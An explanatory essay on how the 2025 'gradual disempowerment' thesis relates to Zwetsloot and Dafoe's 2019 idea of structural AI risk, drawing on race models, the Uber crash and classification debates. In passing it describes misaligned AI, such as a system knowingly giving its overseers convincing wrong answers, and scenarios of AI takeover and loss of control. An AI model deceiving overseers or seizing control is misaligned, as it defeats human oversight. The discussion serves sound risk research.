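# Gradual disempowerment and structural AI risk: how the 2025 thesis relates to the 2019 concept

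## What are the two ideas, and what would count as an answer to how they relate?

Structural risk and gradual disempowerment are two ideas about how AI could do serious harm even if it works as intended and nobody means to cause harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed that analysts study the incentives and environments in which people build and use AI, in addition to the people who misuse it and the systems that fail. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and states in small steps, without machines suddenly seizing control. Gradual disempowerment seems to be an instance of structural risk, but whether it is depends on how one defines both ideas and on some borderline cases.

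A state that keeps nuclear weapons for defence can deter an attack only while enough of its missiles and submarines would survive to strike back, which strategists call a secure second-strike capability. If AI made it much easier to collect and process surveillance data, a rival could track those missiles and submarines and perhaps destroy them. In a crisis, the state's leaders would then have reason to escalate first, even if they didn't want a war, because they might lose the means to respond if they waited. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use this example and point out that the fighting might not involve any AI systems. They leave open how plausible this scenario is.

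Now suppose an ordinary economy has very good AI systems. A firm replaces some of its staff with AI because the AI does the work better or more cheaply, and its competitors do the same or lose customers. Officials hand casework and later policy to AI, and voters rely on AI to judge the results. As wages shrink, the government comes to depend on taxes on AI profits, so it has less reason to care what its citizens want. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it. In the end, people still vote, buy things and hold office, but none of this gives them any control over what happens.

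In both cases the AI does what its makers built it to do, and no one intends the harm. Changing one participant's behavior would not help much. A firm that kept its human staff would lose ground to firms that did not, and a leader who held back in one crisis would leave the same pressure in place for the next. The cases differ in how they end. A nuclear war starts on a particular date, as a result of decisions people make. Gradual disempowerment may have no such date, and it ends with people losing the capacity to make decisions that matter.

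### Accidents, misuse and structure

By early 2019 many discussions of AI risk sorted harms into accidents and misuse. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when someone fakes a video in a political campaign or uses a small drone that recognises its target and carries a bomb. People worried about accidents try to make systems more robust and easier to interpret, while those worried about misuse try to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, for example by reviewing research before it is published.

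Both approaches focus on one agent, the careless engineer or the criminal, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. In social science terms, they emphasise agency, meaning what particular people choose to do, rather than structure, meaning the incentives, rules and surroundings that encourage some choices and discourage others, whoever is choosing. In a bank run, for example, each depositor who expects the others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw too, and the bank fails even though no depositor wanted it to.

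Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective means asking how incentives and environments shape AI, and how AI shapes them. A structural risk is then a harm that arises from the situation many actors are in, so that changing one actor would leave the risk about the same. We can call this the "one-actor test", which checks whether the risk would fall much if a single person, firm or system behaved differently. If it would, the older categories are probably enough.

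*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, defines structural risks slightly differently. It describes them as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. The 2019 criterion is instead about how high a risk is. The difference can matter in borderline cases. For example, a single large firm might be able to lower the odds of a harm substantially but not rule it out. That harm could count as structural under the 2025 definition but not the 2019 one.

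Much of the literature on catastrophic risk concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims or behaviour depart from what their developers or users intend. The 2019 scheme classes this as an accident because the makers did not intend the behaviour. By contrast, Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving its human overseers convincing answers it knows to be wrong. They call it a mistake if the system causes harm without realising it, for example by burning out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Kulveit and colleagues hold that humanity could lose its influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

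### Losing influence by degrees

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation in them. The thesis rests on the claim that these institutions have served people tolerably well so far for two reasons. The first is explicit alignment, in which people deliberately steer institutions through votes and purchases. The second is implicit alignment, in which institutions have to keep people reasonably well and willing to contribute because they need human labour and thought to function.

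Kulveit and colleagues think AI can weaken both, and that losses in one domain make losses in the others harder to resist. In an example from the plain-language summary of *Position*, a society tries to protect people's economic position through laws and public attitudes, but companies that gain from replacing people use their growing wealth to influence those laws and attitudes.

The severity of the end state depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment means that people lose their share of influence but stay well off, while absolute disempowerment means that they lose the means to meet even basic needs. Both appear in the literature. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the disempowered may be numerous and prosperous. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario in which capable AI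 comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they cannot afford to survive. An answer to how gradual disempowerment relates to structural risk must fit both versions or be explicitly limited to one.

Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed this idea, which covers extinction and any other permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's future potential. A comfortable but powerless humanity could therefore qualify, though no amount of automation is enough by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets two conditions: surviving humans have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a country that hands its tax office to AI can often reverse the decision. The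 first requires a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests should have weight.

The definition of structural risk does not require harm on this scale. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy as well as nuclear war, and a monopoly can be reversed because courts can break it up.

### Four possible answers

The 2025 thesis could stand to the 2019 idea in four ways. Each needs a criterion that a case or an argument could fail.

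| Answer | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtype | Every case of gradual disempowerment meets the definition of structural risk, and some structural risks are not gradual disempowerment | A case of gradual disempowerment in which changing one actor would remove most of the risk |
| Refinement | The thesis keeps the causes of the older idea and specifies the mechanism and the end state | A cause that does real work in the thesis and has no place in the older idea |
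| New category | Some cases fail the older definition, or have a cause the older idea lacks | Every case meets the definition, and the older idea already contains every cause |
| A way of looking at other risks | Gradual disempowerment is no separate harm, only an account of what makes other harms likelier | A case in which people lose their influence for good and none of the other harms has occurred |

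The nuclear case is a structural risk but not gradual disempowerment, so the older class, if it is a class, is wider. The subtype answer also requires every case of gradual disempowerment to be a structural risk, which is harder to show. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and having no single agent or defining event as its cause. That favours the subtype answer but doesn't meet the one-actor test, because many agents can take part in a process that one of them could stop. If one company supplied nearly all the AI that firms and governments used, that company might remove most of the risk by changing course. People could still be losing their influence step by step, but the case would not be structural in the 2019 sense.

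Refinement is a claim about explanation, whereas the subtype answer is a claim about which cases fall under a definition. Both can be true, but the subtype answer can also be true while refinement is false. The new-category answer could be based on either a case that fails the one-actor test or a new cause. Only the failing case would rule out the subtype answer, because the test covers what happens when one actor changes, not why the others carry on as they do.

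Suppose people lost their influence only because institutions had stopped needing them, with no competition between those institutions. The case might pass the test even though the pressures that concerned Zwetsloot and Dafoe did little to cause it. Gradual disempowerment would then be a subtype of structural risk by definition, but with a new cause, and calling it simply "new" or "not new" would leave out that distinction.

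Whether the thesis is new also depends on what it is compared with. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, calls them "a new class" of existential-risk scenario. It contrasts them with scenarios in which AI systems rapidly seize control, as do Kulveit and colleagues. That contrast doesn't establish whether the thesis is new relative to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article, which didn't involve an AI takeover either.

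According to the fourth answer, gradual disempowerment matters because of what it leads to. A population without economic weight is easier to push aside, which could make a takeover by misaligned AI more likely. It could also make power concentration more likely, in which a few people gain control over resources and decisions while most people lose it. Race dynamics are similar: when developers or states give up safety for speed because their rivals may do so, accidents become more likely, but we would hardly count the race itself as another accident. A case in which people permanently lost their influence without any human or machine seizing power would refute this answer.

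The older idea is open to a similar doubt. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a perspective, and a perspective does not have subtypes in the way a class of risks does. Shah and colleagues list structural risks as one of four areas, beside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, but they say the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Under their scheme, a case can belong to the structural area even if it also involves misalignment or misuse.

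### The missing citation

Kulveit and his co-authors posted *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as a preprint on 28 January 2025 and replaced it with a second version a day later. The second version does not cite the 2019 article or place its thesis in relation to it. It does cite a 2015 work by Dafoe and a 1984 work by Anthony Giddens, the sociologist known for his theory of how structure and agency shape each other, so it draws on some of the same intellectual background as that article.

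The version they published in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has a different title and is eleven pages long instead of nineteen. Its abstract contains the phrase "systemic risks" and contrasts the thesis with abrupt takeover. Structural risk does not appear in the abstract or the plain-language summary.

A missing citation proves little about the ideas. The authors may not have known the article, or may have thought it was about something else. But without a citation, readers have to compare the cases and causes in the newer thesis with the 2019 criterion and its 2025 restatement themselves.

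The two ideas have one indirect link, in a footnote by Shah, Dafoe and their colleagues at Google DeepMind. They remark that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment", the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people, would be primarily structural risks in their terminology. They take the term "multi-multi alignment" from a 2020 work by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and Krueger also co-wrote *Position*. The footnote covers this neighbouring idea but not gradual disempowerment itself.

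## What did "structural risk" mean in 2019?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article in February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans by then, and the two political scientists worried that such plans would cover too few problems and consider too few solutions. They thought the existing work on accidents and misuse was useful, but objected that it tends to look only at the last step before a harm, such as the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step too, so governments write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict obviously dangerous tools and punish culprits to deter others. These measures miss any important causes that lie further back.

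Zwetsloot and Dafoe first illustrate structural risk with the role of railways in the First World War. On one prominent account, the railways helped turn a crisis into a general war. Armies travelled by train, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited risked facing a neighbour's army before its own was ready, so even leaders who mainly wanted to defend their countries had a reason to mobilise early, which alarmed other governments. On this account, the railways contributed to the war even though they ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a structural cause but doesn't prove that one led to the war.

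They also compare structural risk to an avalanche. When a skier sets one off, we can blame the skier, but if enough snow had built up on a steep slope, the next skier or a gust of wind would have done the same. It may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

The one-actor test comes from the passage just before that comparison. In the two older approaches, the risk could be reduced if a criminal reformed or an engineer took more care. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would "basically be left unchanged" if one agent behaved differently.

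Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't say how to decide which risks are structural. They don't specify how small a change counts as "basically" none, or whether a whole company or government counts as one agent. Even the First World War is hard to classify. It was structural in this sense if it would have happened whichever leader had held back, but a historian who thinks one emperor could have stopped it by refusing to mobilise would not call it structural. People also dispute whether the article describes a class of risks at all, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a class defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries.

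### How AI can change the situation people are in

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI could put pressure on decision-makers, including competent and well-meaning ones, to make harmful or risky choices. Their main example is the threat to second-strike forces. This is a case of strategic instability, in which even defensive states are under pressure to strike or escalate first. Because the pressure comes from fear, leaders might escalate because they doubted their forces were safe, even if the forces were safe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war simply by changing the strategic situation.

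They find the same pattern in computer networks. A state that wants to defend itself has a reason to break into a rival's network in advance, to learn what attacks the rival is preparing. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to watch or to attack, so it has a reason to break in as well. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders, which would make waiting more dangerous and increase the pressure to break in first and to escalate quickly in a crisis.

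Both examples depend on defensive and offensive actions looking alike from outside and on the side that moves first gaining an advantage. Neither requires anyone to be aggressive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want analysts to ask whether any new technology blurs the line between defence and attack, and whether it makes a competition look more winner-takes-all.

### How the situation can change AI

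Conversely, existing pressures can shape how people build and use AI. The article's example looks at first like an ordinary accident. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had registered her about six seconds before the impact, according to a Fortune (2018) report on preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system. The software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode.

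Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace that decision to incentives. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

The NTSB finished its investigation nine months after the article came out, and its findings support this account only in part. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that Volvo had run 20 simulations of the crash and that the car avoided it in 17, which suggests that the missing brake mattered a great deal. But the NTSB also found a technical fault, because the software had failed to identify Herzberg properly as a pedestrian. According to FreightWaves' *Uber's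 "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*, the NTSB named the last step in the chain, the human operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, as the probable cause and treated the company's culture as a contributing factor.

The crash does not clearly meet the one-actor test. Replacing one engineer might have changed little, because the next one would have faced the same boss and competitors. But Uber, a single company, could probably have prevented this crash by leaving the emergency brake enabled. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show that structural causes can lie behind an apparent accident, without claiming that it meets the test. A harm can have structural causes without being a structural risk in the stricter sense.

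Their other example concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that such systems could go badly wrong but thought the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If every defence ministry reasons this way, none has to go first, but each will hold back only while it is confident that the others are doing the same. No authority can impose the same limits on all rival states, as regulators and courts can on competitors within a country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, suggesting that officials in a future race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

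### A race among five developers

Uber's engineers and Work's defence officials both face race dynamics, in which competitors give up safety for speed because their rivals may do the same. A hypothetical example shows why one careful participant may change little.

Suppose five developers are competing to build a powerful AI system. The first to finish deploys it, so the winner's precautions determine how safe everyone is. Any developer that cuts corners finishes before any that doesn't. For illustration, assume the risk of disaster is 1 percent if the winner was careful and 10 percent if it cut corners.

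| Careful developers | Who wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | One that cut corners | 10% |
| One | One that cut corners | 10% |
| Four | The one that cut corners | 10% |
| All five | A careful one | 1% |

If one developer becomes careful, it loses the race and the risk stays at 10 percent. If caution were a smaller handicap and it won one race in twenty, the risk would fall only to about 9.6 percent.

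All five developers would be better off in the last row. Suppose that each cares only about winning without a disaster, and that developers who behave alike have equal chances of winning. Each then has an 18 percent chance of getting what it wants if all cut corners, and a 19.8 percent chance if all are careful. But a developer that cuts corners while the other four are careful has a 90 percent chance. Each therefore has a strong reason to cut corners and to expect the others to do the same.

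In this example, the result of the one-actor test also depends on what the developers are already doing. If all five are cutting corners, no single developer can reduce the risk by changing course, so the situation meets the 2019 criterion. If four are already careful, the fifth can reduce the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent alone, so the situation doesn't meet the criterion, even though the incentives are the same.

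### What formal models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled a more general race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), over five years before the article. They did this work at the Oxford institute with which Zwetsloot and Dafoe were later affiliated. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

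In the simplest version no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. Against this, it makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

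s = µ/(en), and so a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(en)

This holds while µ is smaller than en. When µ is larger, skill matters so much that teams gain nothing by cutting safety, so they take full precautions. When µ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk to 60 percent.

We can apply the one-actor test with these formulas. If one of the five teams took full precautions and the others carried on as before, the careful team would win fewer than one race in ten thousand, and the risk would still be about 80 percent. If the other four noticed and adjusted as though only four teams were racing, the risk would be about 75 percent. In a race between two teams, one team's switch to full safety would lower the risk from 50 to about 44 percent if its rival didn't react. So the 2019 assumption fits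 a race with many teams better than a race between two.

Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because teams that know they are nearly level have more reason to cut safety. But in their model the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model, so that a lead only improves a state's chances. They found that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, making them public reduces the danger on balance, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less.

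Rivalry also does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm can improve on by changing its own behaviour. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. Work's conditional restraint faces the same difficulty.

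How much one actor matters also depends on whose carelessness is dangerous. In the five-developer example and in Armstrong's model, only the winner's carelessness is dangerous. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), every lab's research adds to the danger, whether or not the lab wins. With three labs racing, Gan's illustrative calibration puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent, a figure he takes from a scenario and treats as the upper end of a range. If one lab slows almost to a stop, the other two also slow somewhat, and the probability falls to 57 percent. If a common rule holds all three to the first lab's pace, it falls to 6 percent.

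It is unclear whether a fall from 75 to 57 percent leaves the risk "basically" unchanged. The fall is large for one lab to cause, but it is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. The one-actor test is better treated as a matter of degree, with the five-developer race at one end and Gan's case somewhere in the middle.

All of these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. There is less evidence on how real people behave under such pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development each round. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people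 would play more safely when the maximum was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and, less clearly, when they were behind.

Someone who emphasises structure over character would expect roughly this. But the researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after their registered predictions failed, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Every pair also played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would have chosen without a rival.

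Because one actor's restraint may achieve little, Zwetsloot and Dafoe call for shared norms and institutions to change everyone's behaviour together. These would include agreed limits, ways to monitor them and credible penalties for breaking them. They also want social scientists and historians to join the engineers, ethicists and security experts who already work on AI policy.

### Monopoly, jobs and privacy

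Structural risk covered more than arms races and unstable crises. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also name monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy as harms that AI could cause through structure. They encourage a narrower reading by introducing the subject with nuclear deterrence and cyber operations and giving most of their space to examples of competition. Fudenberg and Koh list the article under "AI races" in their review of earlier work. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, later described structural risks as "a much bigger category" than the others in their scheme, with many of the risks needing an approach of their own.

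The 2019 article covers these three harms in a single sentence, with brief explanations in brackets. AI could favour big companies if it brings increasing returns to scale, meaning that a firm's output grows faster than its costs. It could displace workers if spending on machines instead of wages becomes more attractive to firms. And it could erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect, pass on and sell. Zwetsloot and Dafoe credit other researchers with linking AI to these outcomes and add only that the mechanisms are structural. They give no cases or figures, and they don't discuss what would happen next.

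Still, that sentence matters for the comparison with gradual disempowerment because it shows that structural risk in 2019 already included slow economic change and did not require a race to build dangerous technology. In the nuclear and Uber examples, pressure builds until something happens on a particular day. A monopoly or a labour market with little demand for workers is a lasting condition, and it can develop without anyone neglecting safety, as when a firm replaces its clerks with a reliable AI system.

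The article does not describe a lasting loss of human influence. It covers firms replacing workers, but not whether a government that no longer depended on workers would still listen to them, or whether workers could later regain their position. The people in its longer examples, from heads of government to Uber's engineers, keep the power to decide, and the danger is that pressure leads them to decide badly. Dafoe wrote elsewhere about how competition could erode human values, but he and Zwetsloot left that concern out of this article.

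## Is structural risk a class of risks or a way of looking at them?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural risk range from nuclear crises to lost jobs. Gradual disempowerment can be a subtype of structural risk only if structural risk is a class of risks rather than a way of looking at them. Malaria, for example, is a kind of infectious disease but not a kind of epidemiology, which is a way of studying disease that also works for lung cancer. If structural risk is like epidemiology, comparing it with gradual disempowerment requires different questions.

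The 2019 article mostly fits the comparison with epidemiology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about a "structural perspective" throughout and used the phrase "structural risks" only once, near the end. They also suggested that researchers use the perspective to look for benefits from AI, which would not belong in a class of risks.

### Clarke and Whittlestone's clarification

In a 2022 forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone tried to clear up the ambiguity, drawing heavily on a talk by Zwetsloot. They had noticed people using "structural risk" for different ideas and were unsure themselves where the category ended. The Uber crash, for instance, looks like an accident but has structural causes, so it is hard to classify.

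Clarke and Whittlestone treat structure primarily as a perspective. Taking this perspective means examining how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do things that lead to harm. They repeat the avalanche comparison and add a practical reason for looking at the slope. Many people might set off the avalanche, so preventing it by changing people's behaviour would require stopping all of them.

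Incentives can help cause any risk, including the risk of a deliberate attack. Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much priority structural risk deserves. They suggest asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

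An example shows why the proportions would not add up to 100 percent. Suppose a company under competitive pressure is about to release a poorly tested AI system, and the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. Removing the pressure would lower it to 2 percent. Better testing tools would lower it to 3 percent even if the pressure remained. Structure then seems to account for 80 percent of the risk and poor testing for 70 percent, a total of 150 percent. A government therefore could not divide the risk into a structural part and a technical part, though it could still compare the two measures.

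Clarke and Whittlestone still think the perspective brings out two interesting groups of risks, which match the two halves of the 2019 article. In "AI risks with structural causes", incentives lead people to build or use AI dangerously. In "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, the immediate cause of the harm need not involve AI at all. Both groups cut across accidents and misuse, as their examples show:

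| | Malice or incompetence plays a part | Neither is needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks with structural causes | Engineers disable a car's emergency brake to look good beside competitors; researchers publish language models because it helps their reputations, and others use them for misinformation | Competent people hand more and more control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily |
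| "Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI | Cheap misinformation makes it harder to respond together to a global crisis; AI speeds up biotechnology that then reaches people who want to do damage | States can find each other's nuclear forces; surveillance pays better, so privacy erodes; large firms gain an advantage, so markets become monopolies |

Clarke and Whittlestone say that the handover of control, which resembles the 2025 thesis, is neither misuse nor an accident because it needs no malice or incompetence. But they define accident risk as harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and they took the handover from stories about failures of AI alignment, in which the systems behave that way. By that definition, these stories would also be accidents. The category seems to depend on whether one looks at what the system did or at how careful its makers were.

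Clarke later became less sure that the sorting was worth doing. A commenter on the post objected to its description of the Uber crash as an accident, because the engineers had chosen to put the car's image ahead of safety. Clarke replied that he had not meant it was simply an accident. He said harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a complicated mixture of all three. A risk could be called structural if it was "mostly" about incentives, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" meant and found the exercise confusing and unnecessary.

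His doubt counts against a tidy three-way classification but not against the structural perspective, because he still wanted people to consider incentives whenever they think about AI risk.

### Krueger and Shah on blame

Two years before he co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, Krueger asked people to stop dividing existential risks into accidents and misuse without caveats (*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, 2023). He thought "accident" suggested an unpredictable mishap, which excused developers who should have known better, and "misuse" suggested someone who had set out to do harm. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He expected reckless deployment to be the default for any technology that can do great harm to outsiders, unless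 governments regulate it.

Krueger recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer, but opened his own by claiming that "the large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, which is the kind of claim they had ruled out. The two posts can be reconciled if he meant that incentives are an important cause of most of the ways AI might end in catastrophe, since that claim about causes doesn't require sorting risks into structural and non-structural ones. He added that a risk can be structural even when an out-of-control AI causes the harm.

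Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind safety paper, disagreed about what the words imply. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounded more forgiving, as though no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point and might be a reason to avoid the word in public argument. But he worried that without it people would think developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful.

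Shah's objection to the wording is fair, but calling a risk "accident" or "structural" need not settle who is responsible, because blame is a separate matter from the one-actor test. If five developers in a race all cut corners, each may deserve blame even though no single one could have lowered the risk by behaving better. A firm might also be the only one able to prevent some harm, yet not be to blame because it had no way of foreseeing it.

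Legal categories of culpability don't settle the question either. A comment below Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists five: intent, a side effect the person knew about, recklessness (they knew harm was possible), negligence (they should have known) and accident (nobody could have expected them to know). Uber's engineers would probably fall in the middle. These categories are more precise than a choice between accident and misuse, but they describe what one person knew and wanted, not how much the surrounding incentives mattered.

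Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Krueger's post, wanted to keep "accident" for cases in which an AI system does things its designers never wanted, but he agreed that accidents and misuse don't cover everything. He imagined a war between two countries in which each side's advanced AI system helps its generals fight as they intended, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Krueger doubted that anyone could say the designers had intended that outcome, because people's intentions rarely cover every consequence of what they ask for. The example is hard to classify as either accident or misuse, and one obvious remedy is to add a third category.

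### How the perspective became a class

Other writers had already added that third category, as in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written that their perspective considers how technology "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". The 2022 paper uses the same words to define structural risks as a class, made up of the risks that an AI system causes by shaping its environment in such ways.

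The new definition was also narrower. It kept AI's effect on structure but dropped structure's effect on AI, which was the other half of the 2019 article. Under this definition, the pressure on Uber's engineers would not make the crash a structural risk.

Three months later, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) listed structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks, citing the 2019 article in a footnote. *What we're missing*, a forum post calling for more work on the subject, warns of "unforeseen structural risks" in the plural. Some writers treated structural risk as both a class and a perspective. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) is subtitled "A Structural AI Risk", but its text recommends "a structural risk perspective" for seeing how risks depend on one another.

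By April 2025, Dafoe had co-authored a paper that treats structural risk as a class of risks, the Google DeepMind safety paper by Shah and colleagues. He was one of 30 authors, so he may not have written the definition himself. Shah and colleagues group risks by what would reduce them. With misuse, the user is the adversary, so developers restrict access to dangerous capabilities. With misalignment, the AI system is the adversary, so developers train and monitor it more carefully. Mistakes happen because the world is complex, and standard safety engineering such as testing helps. Structural risks come from incentives and culture, and reducing them often requires new norms or institutions.

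Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope because a single developer can do little about norms and institutions. They add that deciding what would count as a solution may take a wider political discussion. Technical work could still help, because a government can require AI models to follow a rule only if developers know how to train models to follow it.

Samuel Albanie, a co-author, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the areas aren't a clean categorisation and are mainly useful for organising countermeasures. He also acknowledged that the approach does not explicitly handle harm that builds up piecemeal across many actors, perhaps at different AI companies. He was answering a question about AI systems asking one another for dangerous information, but this gap also matters for structural risk.

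### Three definitions in one paper

Shah and colleagues describe structural risks in three ways. In their summary, they use the version of the one-actor test based on whether a single change would have prevented the harm. In a diagram, they add that "no single agent is at fault", which resembles Shah's comment to Krueger two years earlier. In the section on structural risks, they cite the 2019 article and describe harms that no human or AI intends. They also require that the causes extend over long enough that people would, in principle, have plenty of time to counteract them. This timing separates structural risks from mistakes, which come from a short sequence of outputs.

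These descriptions don't always fit the same cases. One of the paper's examples is that AI entertainment and companions could distract people from more genuine pursuits and relationships. The harm is unintended and slow, but a person could often avoid it by spending less time with the companion. If two countries' automated defences escalated a border incident within minutes, changing one side's system might not have prevented the fighting. But nobody would have had much time to intervene, unless the years spent building the systems count.

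The list of examples also connects the two ideas more directly than the paper's footnote on multi-multi alignment does. It includes the possibility that AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control, and cites Kulveit and colleagues among others. Within three months of the preprint, a paper co-authored by Dafoe had classed gradual disempowerment as a structural risk. This is good evidence of how some researchers saw the relation, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Shah and colleagues give no argument for the classification and say the listed problems may or may not count as severe harm.

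### Kilian's three kinds

If structural risk is a class of risks, it should be divisible into kinds. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) starts from Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups and adds a third.

In his first kind, "antecedent structural causes", a social condition precedes the danger from AI. One example is software developers' custom of publishing their work openly. This has many benefits, but it could spread an unsafe model before anyone understands what it can do, and developers can't recall a released model. He also worries that businesses and governments will hand decisions to AI for efficiency, giving up a little control each time.

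With "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first. Kilian's examples are recommendation algorithms, which he thinks change people's preferences so that their behaviour becomes easier to predict, and AI's threat to nuclear deterrence.

Kilian calls his addition "deleterious feedback loops". For example, companies race to release AI systems, and governments invest more because they fear falling behind their rivals, which intensifies the race. In another example, China's merging of civilian and military research increased American distrust. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips, and he argues that this created a black market and pushed China to develop its own chip industry faster. Such a cycle can get worse even if neither side starts with bad intentions.

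Kilian's scheme is useful for tracing causes, but his three kinds of structural risk overlap. He says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so the third kind cannot be separate from the other two. Race dynamics appear both as an antecedent cause, when competition leads a developer to release an unsafe model, and as a feedback loop. Kilian compares the classification to a chicken-and-egg problem.

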